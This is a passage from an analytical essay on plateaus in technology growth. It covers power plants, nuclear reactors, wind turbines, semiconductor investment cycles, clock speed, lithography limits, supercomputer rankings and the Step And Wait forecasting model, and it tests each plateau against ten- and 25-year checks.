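Until the late 1960s, new plants became larger and produced more per employee. After that, output per employee fell by half within about 12 years. Part of this fall occurred because the plants were used less, partly due to weak demand. But even if the plants of 1978–80 had run as much as those of 1966–68, their output per employee would have been about a third lower, assuming the same number of staff. New plants had also started to use slightly more fuel per unit of electricity.

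In 1982, Gordon's team telephoned the managers of 17 plants that had far more employees than his equations predicted, an average of 366 instead of 126. The managers reported unexpected maintenance problems, particularly with supercritical boilers.

Yet Hirsh argues that most utility managers did not recognise, or did not want to believe, how serious the technical problems were, and usually concentrated on finance. The energy crisis was as convincing an outside explanation as the Depression had been in 1935. An observer who looked only at the size of the largest unit and the state of the economy would have seen little difference between the two cases.

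The most useful difference was that the newest plants performed better than their predecessors in 1935 but worse by 1980. Someone looking at a plateau today could check whether the latest large projects perform better than earlier ones. This test is sensible, but we chose it with hindsight from two cases, and it would not have predicted that growth would remain stalled after reliability recovered.

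### One shock with opposite outcomes

An outside event can also reduce demand permanently. The oil shocks of the 1970s hit both gas-fired power stations and oil refineries, and Wilson found that both industries stopped growing in the developed countries by the early 1980s. American rules banned generating electricity from natural gas, to save what seemed to be a scarce fuel for more valuable uses.

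Construction of gas plants boomed about a decade later, while refining capacity fell and did not recover in the period Wilson studied. Gas plants had lost access to their fuel, partly because of rules that governments could reverse. Demand for refined products had fallen because high prices led people to buy more efficient cars and industry to use less energy. An observer in 1982 who knew that the oil shocks had caused both plateaus would still have had no reason to expect such different results. Asking whether customers would want the product again after the shock would have been more useful.

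### Nuclear power

In a nuclear power station, a reactor takes the place of the boiler. The first commercial-scale reactor opened in 1956 at Sellafield in Britain with a capacity of 50 MW. Within 20 years a German unit had reached 1,300 MW, and in 1984 a 1,500 MW unit opened at Ignalina in Lithuania. From 1956 to 1984, the capacity of the largest reactor doubled every 5.7 years on average.

Reactor size then barely grew for 34 years, until a clearly larger reactor, with a capacity of about 1,750 MW, entered service in 2018 at Taishan in China. The plateau spanned six missed doublings, so it counts as a lasting slowdown at both checks. Starting the count with the German unit instead of Ignalina would not change either result.

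Reactors quickly became larger because many of their costs depend little on size. A utility has to obtain permits, guard the site and arrange for waste disposal whether the reactor is large or small, so it had a reason to build the largest reactor available. The average new reactor was almost as large as the largest yet built. But the largest reactor became five times as powerful in the ten years after 1956, which left designers little time to learn from each size. They were again designing by extrapolation, which Wilson and Grubler link to the rising cost of large reactors.

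Construction starts followed a different path from reactor size. Builders worldwide started a little over 40 reactors in 1976, the peak year, but fewer than ten a year throughout the 1990s. This was a fall as well as a plateau, and it counts as a lasting slowdown in 1986 and again in 2001. Reactor size reached its record eight years after starts peaked, because reactors take so long to build. Anyone watching only the size of completed reactors would have learned about the slowdown very late.

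American utilities ordered dozens of nuclear reactors in 1973 but only a handful in 1975. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall to attribute to regulation, cost or demand. Many people associate it with the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but that happened in 1979, too late to explain the fall. American regulators imposed stricter rules after the accident, and it and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 more plausibly raised costs and opposition for the projects that remained.

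Slower growth in demand fits the timing much better. It also affected coal plants, which suggests utilities were cutting back on large units in general. Reactors were especially risky because they took so long to build that utilities had to guess demand many years ahead.

Rising costs help explain why nuclear construction stayed low when the building of gas plants recovered. Zimmer, the record coal unit, began as a nuclear project, but its owners converted it to coal when they expected to overspend by $3 billion. Costs also rose in France, even though a single state-owned utility built a series of standardised reactors there. Grubler has described the French programme as a case of "negative learning by doing", meaning that reactors became more expensive as the country gained experience. The French experience makes it difficult to blame high costs entirely on American regulation or the variety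 of American designs. By the 1990s, France also had less reason to build more reactors, because existing ones already supplied about three-quarters of its electricity.

The best explanation is therefore that falling demand set off the collapse in American orders and cost kept them from returning. The industry has since revived in some other countries, which shows that no universal physical limit caused the slowdown. China accounted for most new construction starts in the first half of the 2020s, but the world total remained less than half its 1976 peak.

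### Wind turbines

Engineers built very large wind turbines long before wind power became a large industry. American engineers built the Smith-Putnam turbine in Vermont in 1941. One of its blades broke off in 1945, and nobody built a larger wind turbine for more than 30 years. After the energy crisis, several governments tried again. Sweden, for example, paid for research on turbines of 2–3 MW when commercial machines were far smaller.

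The engineers wanted large turbines because doubling the length of the blades quadruples the area they sweep, and therefore the power they can collect, and because taller towers reach stronger and steadier winds. But the programmes in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands did not create lasting industries comparable to Denmark's, where manufacturers began with small machines.

The size of Danish turbines changed little from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. Wilson and Grubler count more than 1,400 turbines built before new ones reached 10% of the size at which they estimate growth will level off. Building so many small turbines let manufacturers find faults while they were still cheap to fix. Public test stations and close contact between companies helped manufacturers apply these lessons to the next design. Once the basic design was reliable, turbines grew quickly, and the largest reached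 3–5 MW by the late 2000s.

A prototype of several megawatts offers few such opportunities. Its builders may have only one or two examples to study, and a broken blade can stop the whole programme. Heymann, a historian whom Wilson and Grubler quote, concluded that testing and improving a complex technology takes at least as much time and money as designing it. The makers of large steam turbines had learned the same lesson in the 1960s, but they already had a large market and proven models to fall back on.

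American wind power had the same contrast, reflected in the title of Serchuk's *Federal Giants and Wind Energy Entrepreneurs* (1995). Serchuk credits competition in the electricity industry with creating independent producers willing to use unconventional technology. Part of that competition came from the 1978 law that had also helped cogeneration plants. By 2002, according to Hirsh and Sovacool, wind power cost less than 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, competitive with new coal and gas plants.

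Long periods of experimentation are normal in energy. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) found that 16 technologies took 22 years on average to go from first development to widespread commercial growth. This period was shorter for technologies that could easily replace an existing one, but it did not clearly depend on unit size or initial cost. Someone assessing a technology after ten years could therefore easily mistake slow preparation for failure.

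Wind power is difficult to classify under the rules for plateaus. If experimental machines count, the Smith-Putnam turbine starts a plateau that was still running after 25 years. The government prototypes then start another, since commercial turbines had not clearly passed the prototypes ten years later and were only beginning to do so after about 25. Both plateaus would count as lasting slowdowns at the 10-year and 25-year checks.

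But neither record followed a period of steady growth. Engineers had jumped to a size that the industry could not yet use, so there was no earlier doubling time for calculating missed doublings. A list of record prototypes would have suggested two long slowdowns in a technology that had hardly started to grow. The flat period among commercial turbines in Denmark also fails the test, because it came before the rapid growth. Wind power should therefore not count as a plateau in a base rate. In 2011, Wilson and Grubler thought that turbine size was still far from its limit, particularly at sea, and manufacturers have since built much larger offshore turbines.

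### Flat spending on solar power

Solar power shows how spending can stay flat while the amount built each year keeps rising. The cost of electricity from solar panels fell by about 70% between 1980 and 1995, according to Hirsh and Sovacool, who credit research that followed the 1978 law. The cost fell by an average of 7.7% a year.

Suppose that the price of the panels themselves fell at a constant rate for 15 years, starting at $10 per watt, and that a buyer spent $100 million on them every year. The first year's budget would buy 10 MW. A year later, the price would be $9.23 and the same budget would buy 10.8 MW. By the end of the 15 years, the price would be $3 and annual additions would have more than tripled to 33 MW without any increase in spending.

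The effect is smaller for a complete solar plant because the owner also pays for land, wiring and labour. If panels made up half the initial cost and other prices stayed the same, the final year's budget would buy only about 54% more capacity than the first year's. A forecaster who converts spending into capacity therefore needs the price of the whole project.

Worldwide spending on renewable power was also roughly flat for several years in the 2010s, while annual additions of solar capacity kept rising. Spending began to grow again around the start of the 2020s. The result of the ten-year check on this spending plateau depends on when the plateau began. If it began early in the decade, spending had only just started to recover by the time of the check and had not yet grown for three years. The 25-year check will not be possible until the second half of the 2030s, so no one can yet call the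 plateau a lasting slowdown by that standard.

Gordon cites estimates that the quality-adjusted price of generating equipment fell rapidly until the late 1960s and then rose. A utility that kept its equipment budget flat in the 1970s would therefore have bought less capacity each year, a decline that spending figures would not show.

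## Investment cycles and technical limits: semiconductors and computers

In current dollars, chip makers spent about as much on factories and equipment in 2015 as they had in 2000. Over that period, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose more than a hundredfold. Investment then jumped to a record within three years. Some technical measures of chips and computers also stopped improving, while others kept improving long after experts expected them to stop.

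### Why investment comes in waves

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits onto thin discs of silicon. IC Insights' *Three Companies to Account for 52% of Semiconductor CapEx in 2014* (2014) put the cost of building and equipping an advanced fab at $4 billion. In 2022 Intel announced two fabs in Ohio for an initial $20 billion. If those figures are comparable, the cost of a fab doubled about every six years. Each generation costs more because smaller circuits need more precise machines and more processing steps. Chip makers also have to commit the money years before production starts. Intel first planned to start production in Ohio in 2025 and has since postponed it to 2030 or 2031.

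A company therefore orders a fab without knowing what its chips will sell for when it opens. It can raise the money most easily when prices are high, which is also when its competitors are ordering. Suppose demand is 10% above world capacity and five companies each order a fab that will add 5%. Two fabs would close the gap, but all five open at about the same time and prices collapse. The owners keep running them because they have already paid for the buildings and machines, and chip sales still cover materials and labour. New orders stop until demand catches up.

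In an extreme case, chip makers raised capital spending by 84% in 2000, according to Vision Systems Design's *Gartner Dataquest forecasts 2001 semiconductor-market decline* (2001). Bill McClean, president of the research firm IC Insights, was already warning that the market could not absorb another 50% increase, according to Lunday (2000). In 2001 the chip market had the worst decline in its history. Capital spending fell by 29% to $44.4 billion, according to Vision Systems Design's *Gartner Dataquest says 2002 marks the beginning of the road to recovery* (2002). A speaker in the National Research Council's symposium report *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) saw considerable excess investment, mostly in foundries, which make chips that other companies design.

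TechInsights' *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry* finds that changes in demand triggered each cycle. Overbuilding can still contribute, because a drop in demand does far more damage when many new fabs are about to open. The research firm Gartner blamed the 2008 slump partly on excess spending in 2006 and 2007, according to domain-b's *Global economic squeeze leads 26-per cent decline in 2008 semiconductor capital equipment* (2008). Capacity changed much less than investment during the slump. Electronics Media reports that chip makers cut capital spending by 29% in 2008 and 40% in 2009, yet total wafer capacity fell by only 6% in 2009, the largest drop on record.

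Chip prices are rising steeply again. Gartner forecasts that revenue from memory chips will almost quadruple in 2026, from $220 billion to $837 billion, while revenue from all other chips grows by 22% (IT-Online, *Semiconductor revenue on track to hit $1,6trn this year*, 2026). Investment has responded more slowly. *Semiconductor capex to jump 20 percent in 2026* (van Gerven, 2026) reports an estimate of $200 billion for the year. On these figures, investment would fall from about 21% of chip sales in 2025 to 13% in 2026, but the investment estimate dates from April and companies may have planned more spending since. Gartner expects more capacity in 2027 but no glut that year.

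### The plateau after 2000

The table shows world capital spending by chip makers. The second column converts it to 2000 dollars using US consumer prices, which rose by about 46% from 2000 to 2018 and 87% from 2000 to 2025. The last row assumes 3% inflation in 2026.

| Year | Current dollars (billions) | 2000 dollars (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 43 | 47 |
| 1999 | 34 | 35 |
| 2000 | 62 | 62 |
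| 2001 | 44 | 43 |
| 2003 | 30 | 28 |
| 2004 | 46 | 42 |
| 2007 | 63 | 53 |
| 2009 (forecast) | 23 | 18 |
| 2011 | 66 | 50 |
| 2013 | 57 | 42 |
| 2015 | 64 | 47 |
| 2018 | 106 | 73 |
| 2019 | 103 | 69 |
| 2022 | 183 | 107 |
| 2023 | 172 | 97 |
| 2025 | 166 | 89 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 104 |

The estimates come from different firms, and some are calculated from one year's total and the percentage change. The 1996 figure is from Semiconductor Digest. Gartner's estimates cover 1999 to 2009, including those in *Worldwide Semiconductor Capital Equipment Spending to Decline by 15 Percent in 2005* and *Worldwide semiconductor industry capital spending will decline by 47.9 percent* (2010). The 2015 figure is from Gartner (2016), and those for 2022 and 2023 are from Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024). IC Insights' estimates for 2011, 2013, and 2018–19 appear in its *Five Companies to Account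 for 64% of $61.4B Semiconductor Capex in 2012*, CENS's *Samsung, Intel, TSMC to Account for Over Half of Semiconductor CapEx* (2014), and IC Insights' *Foundry Capex to Account for 34% of Total Semi Capex in 2020* (2020). The last two rows are Semiconductor Intelligence estimates reported by van Gerven. The apparent fall after 2023 may come from this change of source, since Semiconductor Intelligence's estimates show spending rising by 7% in 2025.

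Spending passed its 2000 peak in 2007, by less than 2%, according to Gartner's figures. In IC Insights' series, the record came about a decade after the peak. The firm expected a record of $63.3 billion in 2012, according to Monitor Daily (2011), but later put 2011 spending at $65.6 billion. Spending in 2007 and 2011 was no more than 10% above its 2000 level, and under the rules, the plateau lasted until 2017 or 2018.

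The date is clearer for sales of chip-making equipment, because one organisation counted them throughout. SEMI (2017), the equipment makers' trade association, reported that sales first exceeded the 2000 high of $47.7 billion in 2017, and its final figure for that year was $56.6 billion. The plateau therefore lasted 17 years in current dollars.

Adjusting for inflation makes the plateau longer. Capital spending passed the 10% margin in 2018, while equipment sales had only just returned to their 2000 level in 2020 and passed the margin in 2021. The case also counts as a fall because, in constant dollars, capital spending was more than 10% below the peak in every year in the table between 2000 and 2018.

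At the ten-year check in 2010, investment was in a lasting slowdown in both current and constant dollars. At the 25-year check in 2025, the result depends on whether spending is adjusted for inflation. From 1996, the last year before a downturn, to the peak of 2000, capital spending grew at a rate that would double it in 7.5 years in current dollars, or 10 years in constant dollars. To count as a resumption, later growth would need to double spending in no more than twice that time, which is 15 years in current dollars or 20 in constant dollars.

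Measured in constant dollars, as the rules require, capital spending and equipment sales both still count as lasting slowdowns. The doubling time is 24 years for capital spending since 2018 and 27 years for equipment sales since 2021. In current dollars, both would count as resumptions, with doubling times of 11 years for capital spending from 2018 to 2025 and just over six years for equipment sales from 2017.

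This verdict is fragile. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, capital spending will have grown fast enough since 2018 to double in about 15 years, even after inflation, and a check one year later would find that growth had resumed. The choice of data source could also change the verdict, because Gartner put equipment sales in 2000 at $39.9 billion, 16% below SEMI's figure, and that gap is larger than the 10% margin. The earlier trend is uncertain too, because four years is a short period in such a cyclical industry. Chip sales quadrupled in the 1990s, so the industry had clearly been growing fast, but they suggest a higher earlier rate than those four years do, which would make the test harder to pass.

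The plateau is partly due to chip makers overbuilding so much in 2000 that even steady growth in investment from the 1999 level would have taken years to exceed the 2000 level. Foundries also let many companies share the same fabs, which probably left less capacity idle.

IC Insights' *Semiconductor Capital Spending Rebound Fails to Materialize in 2015* (2016) concluded that recent spending was typical of a maturing industry, because an expected surge had not come. Capital spending had fallen by double digits in six periods since 1983, and it surged by at least 45% within two years after all of them except the cuts of 2012 and 2013. But equipment sales rose by 37% in 2017, and by 2018 capital spending was about two-thirds above its 2015 level. The surge came a few years late, so the five earlier cases were a better guide than the most recent one.

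Chips kept improving throughout the plateau. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors and Nvidia's V100 of 2017 had 21 billion, about nine doublings in 17 years. Some of the increase came from the V100's larger size, but transistors per square millimetre still doubled about seven times. As with solar panels, flat spending bought more output each year. Chip sales also grew, from $139 billion in 2001 to $630.5 billion in 2024, according to SIA (2025), the US chip industry association.

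### Clock speed and the heat limit

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 million steps a second (5 MHz) in 1978, and the fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in 2004, so clock speed doubled every 2.7 years on average. Intel had expected the Pentium 4's design to reach 10 GHz eventually, but it cancelled a planned 4 GHz model.

Heat was the main obstacle. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly

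P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance of its circuits (how much charge they need per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers make every dimension of a transistor 30% smaller. Capacitance falls by 30%, and if the voltage also falls by 30%, each switch uses 0.7³, or about a third, of the energy. The clock can then run 1.43 times as fast. Each transistor uses about half the power but takes up about half the area, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

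By the mid-2000s, the voltage had fallen to about one volt. Lowering it much further made transistors either too slow or so leaky that they wasted power even when switched off. At a fixed voltage, the same 30% shrink with the same increase in clock speed doubles the heat from each square millimetre. After a few generations, no affordable fan could have cooled the chip.

Chip makers instead used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. If a core's clock speed and voltage both fall by 20%, its power use falls to 0.8³, or about half, of its original level. Two such cores use about the same power as one core at full speed and can do 1.6 times the work.

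Adding processor cores speeds up a program only if its work can be divided among them. If 10% of a program has to run in sequence, eight cores make it 4.7 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. *Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) includes microprocessor data that show the shift to multiple cores. Clock frequency, power use and the speed of a single thread (one sequence of instructions) levelled off or slowed markedly, while transistor counts kept rising. Training AI models consists largely of calculations that many processors can do at once, so it benefited from the shift more than most software did.

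Clock speed counts as a lasting slowdown at the ten-year check in 2014. IBM's POWER6 chip reached 4.7 GHz in 2007, which technically ended the plateau after three years, but an IBM mainframe chip had reached only 5.5 GHz by 2012. At that rate, clock speed would double in about 22 years, compared with 2.7 years before the plateau. To count as a resumption by the 25-year check in 2029, clock speed would have to reach almost 80 GHz, which is extremely unlikely. The case also counts as growth in another measure, because the computing power of whole chips kept rising.

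### Wafers that stayed at 300 millimetres

Wafer size stopped growing for commercial reasons. A larger wafer holds more chips, and many machines take about as long to process a large wafer as a small one. The standard diameter rose from about 100 mm in the mid-1970s to 300 mm around 2001. The next planned size was 450 mm, with 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm wafer. Intel, Samsung, TSMC and two other companies set up a joint development programme in New York State in 2011. ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, suspended its work on 450 mm wafers in 2013, and the programme ended a few years later.

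Chip makers would have gained most from the move to 450 mm wafers, while equipment makers would have had to pay for much of the development. Equipment makers had already spent heavily on redesigning their machines for 300 mm wafers, and then orders collapsed in 2001. Larger wafers would also have reduced the number of machines they could sell, because a chip maker could produce the same chip area with 56% fewer wafers. If a 450 mm machine handled as many wafers an hour as a 300 mm machine, its maker would have to charge 2.25 times as much to keep its revenue from falling. At that price, the chip maker would save nothing on equipment.

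There were also few customers. In 2013 three companies accounted for 55.5% of the industry's capital spending, according to CENS. Smaller chip makers could not have filled a 450 mm fab and had little reason to help their largest competitors reduce costs. The technical gain was also uneven, because lithography machines project a pattern onto one small part of the wafer at a time, so using a larger wafer saves little time at that step. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2012 to pay for some of ASML's research, but that money also supported a new kind of lithography useful on wafers of any size.

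Wafer diameter has not changed for 25 years and counts as a lasting slowdown at both checks. Wafers have missed about three doublings in area, or half as many in diameter. Chip production kept growing because companies processed more 300 mm wafers and put more transistors on each one.

### Optical lithography and its predicted limits

Lithography prints circuit patterns onto a wafer by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating called a resist. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson 1994, published in a journal in 1995) examined why experts kept predicting the end of lithography. Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and traced the predictions back to 1977.

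The predictions started from a sound piece of physics. The smallest feature a machine can print is roughly

resolution = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the resist and other parts of the process. In 1977 experts took k to be about 1 and believed the numerical aperture could not go much above 0.167. They also expected trouble with wavelengths below about 240 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). With those numbers, the formula gave a limit of 1.44 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

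The figure for the lens came partly from a second formula, for depth of focus, which is the distance above and below the wafer's surface within which a machine can print a sharp pattern. Depth of focus is about 0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture². Manufacturers thought they needed it to be three times the resolution. With k equal to 1, that condition gives a maximum usable numerical aperture of 0.5 / 3, or 0.167.

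| Assumptions | k | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 1.0 | 436 | 0.167 | 2.6 |
| Limit predicted in 1977 | 1.0 | 240 | 0.167 | 1.44 |
| With larger lenses | 1.0 | 240 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| With larger lenses and better resists and process control | 0.5 | 240 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The formula for resolution remained valid, but the numbers experts put into it changed. Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s and designed much better lenses. Manufacturers learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution, which by itself raised the maximum numerical aperture from 0.167 to 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control reduced k to 0.8 in production and 0.5 in research. Henderson argues that the experts mistook current performance for absolute limits because they had worked within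 the same assumptions for so long.

The mistake was expensive, with IBM alone spending more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. X-rays have much shorter wavelengths than light, but the masks were fragile and difficult to make. The alternatives also had to keep up with improvements in optical lithography. Developers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by the time of Henderson's study the machines had to print features of about 0.1 micrometres. Pease, who reviewed X-ray and electron-beam lithography, concluded that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it.

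Henderson also reports the industry's then-latest forecast, that optical lithography would reach its limit at about 0.2 micrometres within three or four years. That forecast failed too. Resor describes a later plan to switch to a new technology at 0.1 micrometres, with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography among the candidates, and says the plan did not last long. According to SemiWiki, optical methods eventually took the industry to its 14 nm generation, although generation names no longer match the size of any printed line. Engineers put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the numerical aperture above 1, and printed dense patterns in several exposures.

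EUV lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the best conventional machines. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The hardest part was making the light source bright enough to process wafers quickly. In ASML's machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second to produce the light. Manufacturers had hoped to use EUV in the 2000s but did not begin high-volume production with it until around 2019.

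The size of the smallest printed feature never plateaued, so this case should not be counted as a plateau. The wavelength of the light used to print chips did stay at 193 nm for about 15 years, but it had fallen by only slightly more than half between the late 1970s and the start of that period, which is too little earlier progress for the flat period to count.

Henderson's study covers predictions of limits for only one technology, which she chose because it had outlasted so many of them. Clock speed shows that some limits hold. A useful check is whether anyone has a way to change each number in the formula. In 1977, larger lenses and better resists were possible, though few people expected them to improve so much. The minimum voltage of a transistor was harder to change because it depended largely on how transistors behave at ordinary temperatures. But the experts were wrong in both cases,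 and Intel was too optimistic about clock speed.

### Supercomputers that left the list

A series can also flatten because its largest members have left it. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest computers twice a year since 1993, using a standard test of scientific calculation. From 1993 to 2013, the speed of the top machine rose from 60 billion to 34 quadrillion operations a second, doubling about every 13 months. China's Tianhe-2 then held the record for exactly three years, just long enough to count as a plateau. At the earlier rate, the top speed would have doubled almost three times in that period. By the ten-year check in 2023, growth had resumed at about 55% of the old rate, with a doubling every 23 months since 2016, so the case counts as a slower resumption. Its 25-year check is due in 2038.

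AI supercomputers grew much faster. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 of them for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found that the performance of the leading systems rose 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, doubling every nine months. The number of chips in each system and the performance of each chip both rose about 1.6-fold a year. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year in constant dollars. Summit, the American government machine that led in 2019, cost about $200 million, while Colossus, which xAI was running in March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion.

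For comparison, Pilz and colleagues report that the performance of the top machine on the TOP500 grew 1.45-fold a year from 1994 to 2023. That seems too low, because the record rose from 170 billion operations a second at the end of 1994 to 1.19 quintillion in 2023, or about 1.7-fold a year. AI systems still grew considerably faster, but the two measures differ. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, while Pilz and colleagues measured theoretical performance with 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but sufficient for much AI training. Chip designers have concentrated on improving that kind of calculation.

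Ownership explains much of the rest. Governments paid for most of the machines that shaped the TOP500, and their budgets grew slowly. Companies then began building much larger systems to train and run commercial AI models. Submitting a machine to the TOP500 is voluntary, and companies gain little by taking an expensive system out of use to run the test. China also stopped submitting its fastest machines.

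Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold. The ratio between them therefore rose by about 42% a year, or roughly eightfold in six years. By March 2025, the largest known public system, El Capitan in California, had only 22% of the performance of Colossus, a company system. These figures imply that the best company system in 2019 had about half the performance of the best public one. A list of public machines would therefore have included the leading system in 2019 but not in 2025.

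The missing systems cannot explain why the TOP500 slowdown began in 2013. At the start of 2019, the largest known AI supercomputers still belonged to governments, so the list probably still included the largest machines. The slowdown of the 2010s was mostly real, but in the 2020s the list increasingly understated how fast the largest computers were growing.

Even the data on AI supercomputers may include a plateau. Colossus had a little over 50 times the performance of Summit, which is only 1.9-fold growth a year between the two record holders. The rate of 2.5 comes from a line fitted to all systems that ranked among the ten largest when they opened. Pilz and colleagues also found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend. They could not tell whether these remained the largest until 2021 or whether their data had missed other systems. If these systems did remain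 the largest, the record was flat for about three years just before the fastest growth in AI spending.

They estimate from chip production and sales that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The same comparison can help identify a false plateau. If the largest listed machines stop growing while sales of the chips inside them keep rising, the new machines may not be on the list.

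## What studies of many technologies have found

Studies that collect all the technologies in a market find that flat periods of several years are normal, although they measure performance and not investment. These studies are a better source than a list of famous plateaus, which can't show how often a technology goes flat for a few years and then improves again. Airliners, reactors and processor clock speeds are well-known cases partly because their plateaus lasted so long.

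### Flat years and sudden improvements

In a 2005 article, the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis traced 14 technologies in four markets. Most had long flat periods followed by sharp improvements, rather than a single S-curve. In *Demystifying Disruption* (2010), they found the same pattern in 36 technologies in seven markets. They included every technology in each market, and counted technologies as separate only if they used different scientific principles. Incandescent bulbs, fluorescent lamps and LEDs are three technologies, but bulbs with carbide filaments and bulbs with tungsten filaments are both incandescent.

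The researchers define a technology's performance in a given year as that of the best product on sale, excluding laboratory prototypes. They use one measure for each market, such as light per watt for lamps or dots per square inch for printers. Where records are missing, they assume performance stayed flat only if a later source confirms that nothing changed.

Their example of a long wait is gas-discharge lighting, which stopped improving while arc-discharge lamps improved every few years and overtook it. After almost 20 years, gas discharge improved substantially and regained the lead. This doesn't count as a plateau under the rules used here, because performance had never grown fast enough. Later work estimated that gas discharge improved by 2% a year. At that rate performance doubles in about 35 years, so 20 flat years miss only a little more than half a doubling.

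A technology that regains the lead may keep it only briefly. Liquid-crystal monitors first overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996. The tubes then regained the lead for a few years, and Sony kept investing in them, but liquid-crystal monitors overtook them permanently in 2001.

### The Step And Wait model

Sood and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. They fitted it to 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 years of data in total. One part predicts the size of the next improvement (the step), and the other predicts how long performance stays flat before it (the wait). Both use the gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that can't be negative.

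Most technologies have taken too few steps for their own history to be a reliable guide, so the model also uses the history of the others. Leaving out some adjustments, the forecast is a weighted average:

predicted wait = w × own average wait + (1 − w) × average wait of all technologies

w = n / (n + c)

Here n is the number of steps the technology has taken, and c is a constant estimated from the whole dataset. The more alike the technologies are, the larger c is. Suppose c is 2 and the average wait across all technologies is four years. The forecast for a new technology is four years. After two ten-year waits, w is 0.5 and the forecast is seven years. After six ten-year waits, the forecast is eight and a half years. The model predicts the size of steps in the same way.

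The model then adjusts for five factors: when the technology was introduced, the order in which it entered the market, the number of competing technologies, the number of its earlier steps and the average length of its earlier waits. Newer technologies take larger steps after shorter waits. When more technologies compete, each takes smaller steps after longer waits, which fits the idea that they share a limited supply of money and researchers.

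The table shows the range of average waits and steps among the technologies in each market. The labels for printers and data transfer appear to be swapped in the original results, so these two rows are labeled here according to the technologies they cover.

| Market | Technologies | Average wait (years) | Performance after a typical step, as a multiple of performance before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 5 | 3.6–19.7 | 1.1–1.4 |
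| Computer storage | 5 | 1.3–10.8 | 1.4–3.6 |
| Monitors | 5 | 3.3–5.1 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Printers | 4 | 2.2–5.2 | 1.8–2.5 |
| Data transfer | 3 | 1.9–5.2 | 6.2–11.8 |
| Car batteries | 3 | 2.6–7.6 | 1.3–1.6 |

For 20 of the 25 technologies, the average wait was longer than the three-year minimum for a plateau. Anyone who took three flat years as a sign that a technology had reached its limit would have been wrong repeatedly.

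These waits were short when measured in missed doublings, though. A technology's long-run growth rate is its average step divided by its average wait, so it misses as much progress during a typical wait as it gains in the step that ends the wait. For the median technology, that is about three-quarters of a doubling. Only the three data-transfer technologies typically missed more than two doublings. By comparison, airliner size missed three doublings and reactor size missed six. This is a rough comparison, because it sets performance against size and uses averages, which hide the longest waits, but it suggests that the famous plateaus were much larger than ordinary pauses.

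The table also helps a little in choosing a reference class. Technologies in the same market tend to have similar waits and steps, so other monitors are a better guide to a new kind of monitor than lamps are.

Sood and colleagues also report that technologies with long average waits between improvements continue to improve in large steps, perhaps because firms use the time to develop better products. This result holds only after the model adjusts for other factors, so it doesn't imply that a long plateau will end in a big jump. In the unadjusted figures, longer waits go with smaller steps (a correlation of −0.32). Incandescent lamps, for example, improved in steps of about 12%, with an average wait of almost 20 years.

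### The five-year test

To test the model, Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of data for each technology, 2005 to 2009, and compared its forecasts with those of other models. The table gives the median error for some of these models. Bass and Gompertz are S-curves shaped slightly differently from the logistic. Errors are in natural logarithms, so an error of 0.20 means that a forecast was typically about 22% too high or 18% too low.

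| Forecast | Without the five factors | With the five factors |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The comparison was reasonably fair because Sood and colleagues also used data from all the technologies to fit the exponential and S-curve models, and started each forecast from the last known value. At least part of Step And Wait's advantage therefore came from its stepped shape. Its lead was less clear when error was measured as a percentage of the actual value. With the five factors included, it tied with the exponential, logistic and Gompertz models at 7%.

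The forecast that nothing would change, which a random-walk model with no trend would also make, did surprisingly well. It beat the exponential and all three S-curves when none of them used the five factors. Waits between steps were typically around four or five years, so many technologies had at most one step in the test period. Step And Wait had the lowest error, or tied for it, for ten technologies. For five of those, its error was zero to two decimal places, almost certainly because it predicted no change and none occurred.

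Step And Wait did badly on some technologies that improved quickly. For LEDs, every model that used the five factors was off by about threefold or more. For laser printers, Step And Wait was off by fourfold and did worse than the exponential model. A model that predicts waits can miss an acceleration. A five-year test also doesn't measure how accurate the model would be at the ten-year and 25-year checks.

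The data also show how easily people overestimate how fast a technology was improving before a plateau. According to Kryder's law, the density of data on hard drives doubles every 13 months, but Sood and colleagues found that magnetic storage took 28 months to double. A forecaster who relied on the law would count more than twice as many missed doublings in the same flat period.

### From performance to investment

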